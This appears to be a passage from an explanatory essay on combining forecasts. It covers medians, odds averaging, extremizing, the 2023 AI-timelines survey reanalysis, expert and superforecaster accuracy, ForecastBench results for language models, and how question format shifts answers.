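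Averaging years also fails if someone thinks the event may never happen. A person who gives a 30 percent chance that it never will can't name a year by which it is 90 percent likely, so they have no year to include in the average at that level. Averaging probabilities still works, because even this person can give a probability for every year.

### Why the median gives one curve

With an odd number of people, researchers can avoid choosing between the two directions by using medians, because the median probability at each year and the median year at each probability give the same curve. Suppose a third person, C, gives the event a 10 percent chance by 2035, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2080. The three people's 50 percent years are 2035, 2050 and 2070, so the median year is 2050. By 2050, A gives the event more than 90 percent, C gives it 50 percent and B gives it about 23 percent,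 so the median probability is 50 percent.

The people who give the event at least a 50 percent chance by 2050 are the same people whose curves reach 50 percent in 2050 or earlier. If they are a majority, the median probability for 2050 is at least 50 percent, and the median year for 50 percent is 2050 or earlier. If they are not a majority, neither statement is true. The same reasoning applies to any other year and probability, so taking the median of the probabilities always gives the same curve as taking the median of the years.

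With an even number of people, the usual median is the mean of the two middle values, so the two directions can differ slightly. With only two people, the median is the mean, so A and B would again get 2044 in one direction and 2052.5 in the other. In a survey of hundreds of people, the difference rarely matters. Adamczewski used the equivalence of the two medians but wrote that he had not found a proof. Hora and colleagues had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that it holds under certain conditions.

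The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If 51 out of 100 people say an event has no chance of happening by 2050 and 49 say it is certain, the median probability is zero. The mean is 49 percent, which reflects the split much better even though nobody gave a figure near it.

### Averaging odds

Averaging probabilities can also hide a large difference between two forecasts. If one person gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, the mean is 5.5 percent. If the first person had said 0.1 percent, a tenth as much, the mean would only have dropped to 5.05 percent.

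The geometric mean of odds responds more strongly to a very low forecast. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1 percent means odds of 1/99, and 10 percent means odds of 1/9. Multiplying these two odds and taking the square root gives about 1/29.8, which is a probability of 3.2 percent. If the 1 percent forecast were 0.1 percent, the result would be 1.0 percent. For n people, the method multiplies all their odds and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

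Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one trusts extreme answers. Someone who says 0.1 percent may have good evidence, which the arithmetic mean largely ignores, but may also be overconfident. If the first person had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would be 5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would be about 0.001 percent. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean for a reader who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. Such a reader gives each expert a 50 percent chance of being right, so if one says 1 percent and the other says 10 percent, the combined probability is half of each, or 5.5 percent.

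The geometric mean of odds doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0 or 100 percent. A single answer of 0 percent has odds of zero, which makes the combined result 0 percent, while a single answer of 100 percent has infinite odds and forces the result to 100 percent. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. Surveys about dates do get such answers. In the 2023 ESPAI, at least half of the people who gave a probability of FAOL within ten years answered 0 percent. For the automation of retail sales work within fifty years, more than a quarter answered 100 percent.

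A researcher can limit extreme answers, for example by treating anything below 1 percent as 1 percent and anything above 99 percent as 99 percent. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the arithmetic mean of the ESPAI probabilities was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10 and 90 percent. He thought those limits were too strict, since the survey included questions about the years at which the probability would reach 10 and 90 percent. He rejected this method for his main result because the choice of limits is subjective and changes the answer so much.

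### Extremizing

Averages also can't be more confident than the most confident person in the group, though sometimes they should be. Suppose an event starts with a 50 percent chance, and two people each find one piece of evidence that raises their own forecast to 70 percent. The average is 70 percent. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the starting odds of 1 by 7/3 twice, which gives odds of 49/9, or a probability of about 84 percent.

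Extremizing tries to recover this lost confidence by moving the pooled probability away from the starting probability. If s is the starting probability, p is the pooled probability and q is the extremized one, a common form of the rule is

odds(q) / odds(s) = [odds(p) / odds(s)]ᵃ

where a is greater than 1. In the example, a = 2 gives the right answer because there are two equally strong pieces of evidence. If both people had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

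The starting probability matters as much as a does. If the event had started with a 90 percent chance and both people had separately found evidence against it and lowered their forecasts to 70 percent, the rule with a = 2 would give about 38 percent. A rule that always pushed forecasts above 50 percent towards 100 percent would wrongly raise the forecast above 70 percent.

Nobody knows how much of a group's disagreement comes from separate evidence and how much from error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) estimates this with a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the influences on it, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster acts on an imperfect sum, Z. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information is the covariance between Z and Z*, which measures how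 closely the two move together. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance, which is the variation unrelated to the outcome.

One study measured how averaging affects noise, bias and information, using four years of forecasts from the geopolitical tournaments sponsored by IARPA. For forecasters who had no training in probability and worked alone, averaging probabilities thirty days before the outcome improved the typical Brier score by about 0.05. Less noise improved the score by 0.07, but the average was also more biased and less informative, which worsened it by 0.02. The bias arises because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. A forecast that should be 95 percent can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so random errors pull the average towards 50 percent. The median largely avoided this problem, as did the probit average, which stretches the probability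 scale to remove its limits before averaging.

A more complex method that usually extremizes the forecasts did better. It reduced bias and noise and combined separate information, and about half of its benefit came from reducing noise. Prediction markets did better still, mainly because they combined more information. None of this helped much with superforecasters, whose forecasts were about equally accurate under every simple or complex rule that needed no record of past performance. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters disagreed mostly because of noise, which an ordinary average already removes.

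They also tested rules fitted to past results. One of these, recalibration, takes the probit average P and computes the probability Φ(b + cP), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, and setting c above 1 makes them more extreme. Recalibration alone worked about as well as versions that also gave more weight to recent forecasts or accurate forecasters. But b and c have to be estimated from questions with known outcomes, and the rule sometimes added noise when the outcome was still weeks away.

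All the questions in the study were open for 180 days or less, and the earliest forecasts that Satopää and colleagues analysed were made about two months before the outcome. For events several decades away, researchers have few past outcomes from which to estimate b and c. Forecasters are also less likely to have separate evidence about such events, since, as Satopää and colleagues point out, they are often about equally ignorant of the distant future. If a researcher extremized a whole date distribution using a starting probability of 50 percent for every year, the median year would not move. The early probabilities would fall and the late ones would rise, so the group would look more certain of the same date.

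The choice among the better rules may not matter much. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many ways of combining forecasts and found that most were similar in accuracy and calibration, though the majority beat both the simple average and the median.

### Reanalysing the 2023 AI survey

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI shows how much these choices matter in a large survey about dates. For each year, Grace and colleagues had averaged the probabilities from the gamma curves fitted to the respondents' answers. Adamczewski changed one step at a time and compared the results.

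Adamczewski tried other standard curves, a different measure of fit, and flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three of a respondent's points, but none of them changed the combined forecast much. The original curve fitting had looked like a serious weakness because the fitted curve often matched two of the points well and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski judged more than 15 percent of the fits extremely poor. He could not fully explain why the changes made so little difference, but suggested that it was because most of the original fits were acceptable.

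Replacing the mean of the probabilities with the median made a large difference. In all six cases he plotted (HLMI, FAOL and four occupations), the median was lower than the mean in the early years and higher later. The distribution of opinion about FAOL explains why. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves give very low probabilities, but a minority give high ones, which raises the mean. For 2080 and 2100, one large group is near zero and another is near 100 percent. A majority consider FAOL almost certain by 2500, but the doubters keep the mean well below the median.

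The table compares the combined forecast that Adamczewski recommends with the original method's results:

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80 percent year for FAOL, 2843, is so late because the mean can't reach 80 percent while a sizeable minority still give low probabilities. For the last row, Adamczewski used the median, but he also merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL and used his flexible curves, so the gap between 2047 and 2073 can't be attributed to the median alone.

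Adamczewski says he chose the median because it gives the same result in both directions, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". The survey data can't show which is more accurate because there is no outcome to check against. Readers have reason to prefer the median if they want the view of a typical respondent, or the mean if they want to give weight to both of the opposing groups.

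He is much more confident that graphs need to show how widely opinions differ. In the earlier graphs, the narrow shaded band around the average curve was a 95 percent bootstrap confidence interval. To compute such an interval, researchers repeatedly draw random samples from the respondents, allowing repeats, and see how much the average changes. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, so with this many respondents it is narrow even if they disagree widely. A band that contained 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

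Adamczewski instead shows the middle half of the curves, and even this band is very wide. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1 percent and another quarter above 60 percent. For automation by 2103, the middle half ranged from 25 to 100 percent. He recommends quoting at least two points of the combined forecast, such as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, instead of a single year. He also notes that part of the spread comes from the survey's design, since respondents received different question formats and descriptions of the event, and both affected their answers.

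## Experts, selected forecasters and the public compared

People who say that a crowd is more accurate than an expert may mean that the crowd's average beats an expert drawn at random, the expert who turns out to have been closest, or an expert picked beforehand. The diversity prediction theorem supports only the comparison with a random expert. The average nearly always loses to the closest expert, as it did in the economists' contests, but nobody knows before the event who that will be. The comparison with an expert picked beforehand is the one that matters in practice, because someone who needs a forecast now can either use the average or pick an expert to trust.

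### When picking one expert pays

Suppose two experts forecast the year of an event. Neither tends to be early or late, their errors are independent, and one has a typical error of 5 years while the other's is 15. The variance of their average is (5² + 15²)/4 = 62.5, so its typical error is 7.9 years. If someone has a probability p of picking the better expert, their expected squared error is

25p + 225(1 − p)

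This is below 62.5 only when p is above 81.25 percent, so picking one expert helps only if a person is more than about 81 percent sure which of the two is better.

| Forecast used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One expert, chosen by coin toss | 11.2 years |
| Average of the two | 7.9 years |
| The better expert, known beforehand | 5.0 years |
| Whichever expert turns out to be closer | 4.3 years |

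The last row assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The worse expert is then closer by chance on about one question in five, so a single past question is weak evidence of skill. Someone who trusts whoever was closer last time will pick the better expert about 80 percent of the time, slightly less often than they need to.

The 81 percent threshold depends on the details of the example. If the two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging helps less and the threshold drops to about 76 percent. If the aim is to minimise the average miss in years instead of the squared error, it drops to about 71 percent. When the experts are closer in skill, averaging may be more accurate than even the better expert. If their typical errors are 10 and 15 years and are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 9 years. With independent errors,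 the average is more accurate than the better expert whenever the worse expert's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's.

Forecasting records can also mislead. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, whom the *Wall Street Journal* named in January 2006 as the most accurate of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation. This is one case, chosen to make their point, but some decline is normal because the winner of a short contest is usually partly lucky.

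People often choose one opinion instead of averaging. In a study that Mannes and colleagues describe, people could combine their own estimate with an adviser's. They kept their own estimate 36 percent of the time, switched entirely to the adviser's 10 percent of the time, and chose something close to the average only 17.5 percent of the time.

### Averaging a few good forecasters

As a compromise, Mannes and colleagues propose ranking the forecasters by past accuracy and averaging the top few, typically three to six. This leaves out the weakest forecasters without requiring anyone to identify the single best one. They call this group a small crowd in their draft and a select crowd in the published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014).

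They tested the idea on the same laboratory estimates and economists' forecasts that they had used to measure the benefit of averaging. For each new question, they ranked people using only earlier results, so a user could have made the same selection at the time. For the economists, they gave recent results more weight than old ones. The small crowd was almost always more accurate than the top-ranked person alone, and often more accurate than the average of a much larger panel. In the published version, which used simulations and 90 existing data sets, select crowds of five were accurate under a wide range of conditions.

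A hypothetical panel of 50 people shows why this works. Ten members have a typical error of 5 years, and the other forty have a typical error of 15 years. No member is consistently biased, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

| Forecast used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One member at random | 13.6 years |
| Average of five members at random | 8.8 years |
| Average of all 50 | 7.3 years |
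| One of the ten better members | 5.0 years |
| Average of five of the ten better members | 3.3 years |

The select crowd of five has less than half the error of the whole panel if the ranking is good. If the ranking is worthless, the five are in effect random, and their error is only a year and a half larger than the whole panel's. Relying on a single member chosen by the same worthless ranking would give a typical error of 13.6 years.

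The advantage of averaging only the five better members' guesses depends on the panel's members sharing errors. If the errors in this panel were independent, the average of all 50 guesses would typically be off by 1.9 years, compared with 2.2 years for the five, because independent errors largely cancel out across many guesses, even mediocre ones. Errors in real panels are usually far from independent, as the economists' forecasts showed.

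People are also more easily persuaded to use a select crowd than an average of everyone. When Mannes and colleagues asked the 96 adults in their film attendance example about averaging only the two best forecasters, most expected an error of 15 people, compared with the 30 that most had expected from averaging all five.

### Academic standing and accuracy

Without a record of people's past forecasts, a researcher can't rank them by accuracy and might choose them by reputation instead. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether reputation is a good guide. They had run an experiment in which 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each worker received one of 18 treatments, which offered different motivations, such as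 a bonus for every hundred points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores.

DellaVigna and Pope then invited 314 economists and psychologists to forecast the average score in 15 of the treatments, after showing them the results of the other three. Of these, 208 gave complete answers. To encourage effort, DellaVigna and Pope promised five randomly drawn participants up to $1,000 each, depending on accuracy. They did not look at the results for the 15 treatments until the academics had answered.

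The average of the 208 forecasts missed by 93 points per treatment, about 5 percent of the typical score, while the individual experts missed by 169 points on average. Over all 15 treatments, the average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the experts. Within single treatments, 37 percent of individual forecasts were closer than the average, and in some treatments most were. But an expert who did well on one treatment often did badly on another, so very few were more accurate than the average overall.

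Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people. Averaging five randomly drawn experts reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99. The formula for correlated errors gives similar values when r is 0.3, with 112 points for five experts and 98 for 20.

Experts with higher academic standing were not more accurate. Associate and full professors made larger errors than assistant professors, and the least cited third of the experts was more accurate than the other two thirds. When DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that standing doesn't help than that it reduces accuracy. Having written a paper on the subject of a treatment didn't help either, and the data rule out a benefit of more than 8 points. Experience running studies on MTurk also didn't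 help. A group of 147 PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate and PhD students to be less accurate.

DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 MTurk workers. Whether the experts beat them depends on the measure:

- On the size of the errors, the experts did better. The undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, the business students clearly so, and the MTurk workers much less accurate.
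- On putting the 15 treatments in order from least to most effective, the experts had no advantage. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the true ranking averaged about 0.4 in all these groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. For each group's average forecast, it was 0.95 for the MTurk workers, 0.83 for the experts and 0.71 for the business students.

The two results are compatible because many non-experts misjudged the general level of effort, and guessing too low for every treatment doesn't change the order of the treatments. A quarter of the MTurk workers gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average across the treatments, a mistake that almost no expert made.

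Forecasts of dates could fail in the same way. Members of the public might put a list of technical milestones in about the right order but date them all ten years too early. But experts who forecast dates may lack the advantage that DellaVigna and Pope's experts had, because nobody can show them three of the answers first.

A short record of accuracy was a better guide than reputation to who would forecast well. Among the non-experts, someone who was 100 points closer on one treatment with a simple cash incentive was about 30 points closer on the other treatments, compared with only 9 points among the experts. DellaVigna and Pope used such records, along with the time people spent and their confidence, to choose the most promising 20 percent of the undergraduates and PhD students. On forecasts not used in the selection, members of this group beat the academic experts by 15 percent.

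### Superforecasters in the geopolitical tournaments

The Good Judgment Project used past accuracy to select forecasters on a much larger scale. From 2011 to 2015, five research teams competed in the IARPA tournament by giving probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named its most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2 percent, superforecasters and moved them into special teams.

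If these people had simply been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back the following year, as Sohn's did, but Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that it stayed high two years in a row. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which summarises the same study, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since superforecasters also worked with one another, and good teammates probably made them more accurate.

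The tournament's questions made it easier to show skill. They generally closed within a year, and the organisers chose them so that reasonable answers would fall between 10 and 90 percent. Forecasters therefore learned quickly how accurate they had been, and there were enough outcomes to separate skill from luck. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that such tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human survival, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

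### Markets and polls

The tournament also compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to enter probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 questions, the market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

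The result therefore depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. A market rewards participants for correcting a price they think is wrong, and those with good records tend to accumulate more money to trade with. A simple average has neither feature, but weighting and recalibrating it makes up for much of the difference.

In a newer comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, compared their probabilities for 16 US Senate races with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. They favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 percent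 chance and Polymarket's price implied 43 percent. Sixteen races on one day are weak evidence because an error about the national mood affects many of them at once. The company also had a commercial interest in the result.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises its 2025 report on the accuracy of these forecasts.

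Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations of individual accuracy scores, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

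Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence was weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

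Equal scores overall concealed errors in opposite directions. Everyone underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more than experts. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
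| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question asked in which year AI would win a gold medal. Events given a 2.3 percent chance should still happen occasionally, so one such surprise would prove little. All four surprises were in the same direction, but they are not independent tests, because they all depended on AI progressing faster than the forecasters expected. The experts did better but still poorly. On the olympiad question alone, their forecast of 8.6 percent gets a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3 percent, and both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent.

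Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

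In these examples, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The two groups may therefore not be equally reliable on a particular technology, even though they tied overall, and the AI results don't show that experts are generally better at forecasting technology.

Short-term accuracy also gave little guidance about whom to believe on long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A crowd selected by these scores would therefore not have differed clearly from everyone else in its views on the long-term risks.

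### The public, superforecasters and language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench adds AI systems to the comparison. Most of them are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the other half are about changes in published data, such as whether expected inflation will be higher a year later.

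At first, the median forecast of the public ranked second, behind only the superforecasters' median. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that it had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, behind many language models. The superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. On questions from forecasting platforms, GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market forecasts it was given, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

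By July 2026, the superforecasters' lead over AI systems had almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by an AI company from the same month, still ranks the superforecasters' median first overall. On the questions from forecasting platforms, a system from Cassi AI had moved ahead of them.

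The 39 superforecasters can be compared with newer AI systems only indirectly. They answered once, in July 2024, while the newer systems answered later questions, so their relative standing depends on how the results are adjusted for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The human entry is also the median of a crowd, and an individual superforecaster would usually do worse, so comparing one AI system with one person would favor the AI more.

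*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses scores on the questions from forecasting platforms, using an index that gives 50 points for always answering 50 percent and 100 for perfect forecasts. On 11 August 2026, Cassi AI's system had 76.6 points and the superforecasters had 75.6. But both had seen the market price from about ten days before their forecasts were due, and copying it would have earned about 70.9 points. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests.

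The superforecasters came close to doing so. On the 57 of these questions that had resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due. This is some evidence that good forecasters can improve on a market price they have seen, but it doesn't show that they would beat the market without seeing it.

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions, so their results can be compared directly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Metaculus professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings in summer 2026. When Metaculus combined all 274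 AI systems instead of only the best ten, the AI team's deficit grew to 12.08 points.

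## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

People who ask forecasters about dates can either name years and ask for probabilities (the fixed-years format) or name probabilities and ask for years (the fixed-probabilities format). Answers in both formats are points on the same curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2045 should therefore answer "50 percent" when given 2045, and "2045" when given 50 percent.

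Psychologists call it a framing effect when answers change with the wording or format of a question, although the thing asked about stays the same. To detect one without asking anyone twice, researchers split a large group at random, so that the two halves hold similar beliefs, and give each half a different format. If people answer coherently, the median probability for each year and the median year for each probability trace the same curve, so the two halves' medians should match, apart from chance differences between the halves.

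### The gap in the 2023 AI survey

Grace and colleagues made this comparison in the 2023 ESPAI. For HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined curve of the half given fixed probabilities reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040. The curve of the half given fixed years reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed years had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

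The doubling does not come from the curve fitting, because it is already there in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent expected a 10 percent chance of HLMI after 5 years, 50 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 50. In the fixed-years half, the medians were 10 percent after 10 years, 30 percent after 20 and 50 percent after 40. Joining the fixed-probabilities medians with straight lines allows a comparison at the same dates:

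| Chance of HLMI within | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | about 77% | 50% |

The fixed-years answers are lower at all three dates, so the whole curve is shifted later. This shift helps distinguish between the explanations, because some predict a flatter curve instead.

The answers about a single occupation, retail salespeople, show much the same pattern. At least 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities half said automation would reach a 50 percent chance by 2043 or earlier. If the two halves had agreed, no more than about 15 percent of the fixed-years half would have given automation by 2043 less than a 50 percent chance, but a quarter of them gave it 30 percent or less. The median answer in that half was exactly 50 percent.

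For FAOL, the automation of every occupation, the medians are barely compatible. The half of respondents given fixed probabilities put a 10 percent chance at 40 years and a 50 percent chance at 70 years. A straight line between those points gives about 23 percent at 50 years, but the half given fixed years put the chance at 50 years at 10 percent.

The question format changed the HLMI forecast more than a year of news did. The combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, while the two formats in 2023 produced dates 17 years apart. The trend toward earlier dates remains despite this difference, because even the 2023 fixed-years forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

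AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the analysis covered 1,580 respondents and that the 50 percent date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. Its article gives only this combined date, so it is unclear whether the gap between the formats persisted. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the questions have been almost identical every year, and the organisers kept every version after finding that framing affected the answers. The 2042 date therefore probably also combines an earlier date from one format with a later date from the other. As long as the formats remain equally mixed, the five-year move between the surveys still fairly measures the change in opinion.

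### A survey that used both formats on experts and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, also used both formats, on a question much further from the respondents' daily work. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Each person answered in one format. The medians were:

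| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists already | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year at 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year at 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year at 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The formats agree up to 2034. The fixed-probabilities answers put the chance between 10 and 50 percent for any year from 2030 to 2050, and both 25 and 30 percent are in that range. By 2100 the formats differ. The researchers gave 70 percent when the question named the year and 90 percent in the fixed-probabilities format. The public gave 60 percent when the question named the year, but their fixed-probabilities answers had already reached 90 percent by 2075. The gap is larger for the public than for the researchers, but for both groups, as in the ESPAI, probabilities are lower when the question names the year.

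Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the year at which the curves reached 50 percent (p = 0.882). This is weak evidence against a gap like the one for HLMI, because the fixed-years questions named no year between 2034 and 2100. For most respondents the 50 percent point would fall between those years, where its position depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The ESPAI asked about three future dates within 40 years and had far more respondents.

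### Anchors and cautious probabilities

Some explanations start from anchoring, the tendency of a number in a question to draw answers towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reported an early test of the two formats. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named values that they thought had a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being above the truth. A second group saw the medians of those values and gave the odds that each one was above the truth. If the two groups had agreed, the odds would have been about 9 to 1 for or against. The median odds were only 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent instead of the 90 percent that the first group had meant.

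Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people may take a stated value as a reasonable guess, or may start from even odds and adjust too little. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities would have the same effect. All three pull answers towards 50 percent, so with dates they would make early years seem too likely and late years too unlikely. The year given a 50 percent probability would not change.

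This fits the answers about 2100 in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, and those about retail salespeople. Most respondents expected that job to be automatable fairly soon, so a pull towards 50 percent lowers the probability for 2043 and makes the forecast later. But it does not fit the answers about HLMI. The half given fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance at 20 years, so a pull towards 50 percent should not have changed the answer for that date, yet the half given fixed years answered 30 percent.

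The FAOL answers are harder to explain by anchoring. The fixed-probabilities half put even a 10 percent chance 40 years away. Naming 10, 20 and 50 years to the other half should have drawn their probabilities up towards 50 percent, but the medians were 0, 2 and 10 percent. Many respondents entered exactly 0 or 100 percent, so they were not generally reluctant to give extreme answers.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for the categories a question lists, so a range gets more probability in total when the question splits it up. The three years in the HLMI question divide the future into four periods (up to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and later or never), so equal shares would give 25, 50 and 75 percent at the three dates. That is close to what the fixed-probabilities half believed,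 so this tendency would produce almost no gap for HLMI. For FAOL it would produce much earlier dates with fixed years, the opposite of what happened.

A few people may have misread the fixed-years question in a way that makes the dates later. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of happening in the first ten years, 30 percent in the next ten and 20 percent after that should enter 50, 80 and 100 percent. If they enter 50, 30 and 20 instead, the event looks much less likely to happen within the longer periods. In the 2023 ESPAI, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative chances, and 7 of them gave sets that added up to 100 percent. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but their check would miss anyone who made the same mistake with rising numbers, such as 10, 30 and 60. The mistake was probably not typical, though. Other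 respondents, chosen at random, answered the retail question in the same format, and their medians of 50 percent at 20 years and 90 percent at 50 years already add up to 140 percent.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Other explanations attribute the error to the fixed-probabilities format, in which people supply the values themselves and usually give ranges that are too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates of quantities, including the dates of historical events, and told them how sure they should be that the true value lay between the two. The true value fell inside the range much less often than that, and some ranges were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be.

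The same people can be much less overconfident when they only have to judge a statement. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, found strong overconfidence when people produced ranges and little when they gave probabilities for stated claims about the same kind of facts. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) proposed in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* that this happens because people recall a small sample of similar cases and treat it as representative of all of them.

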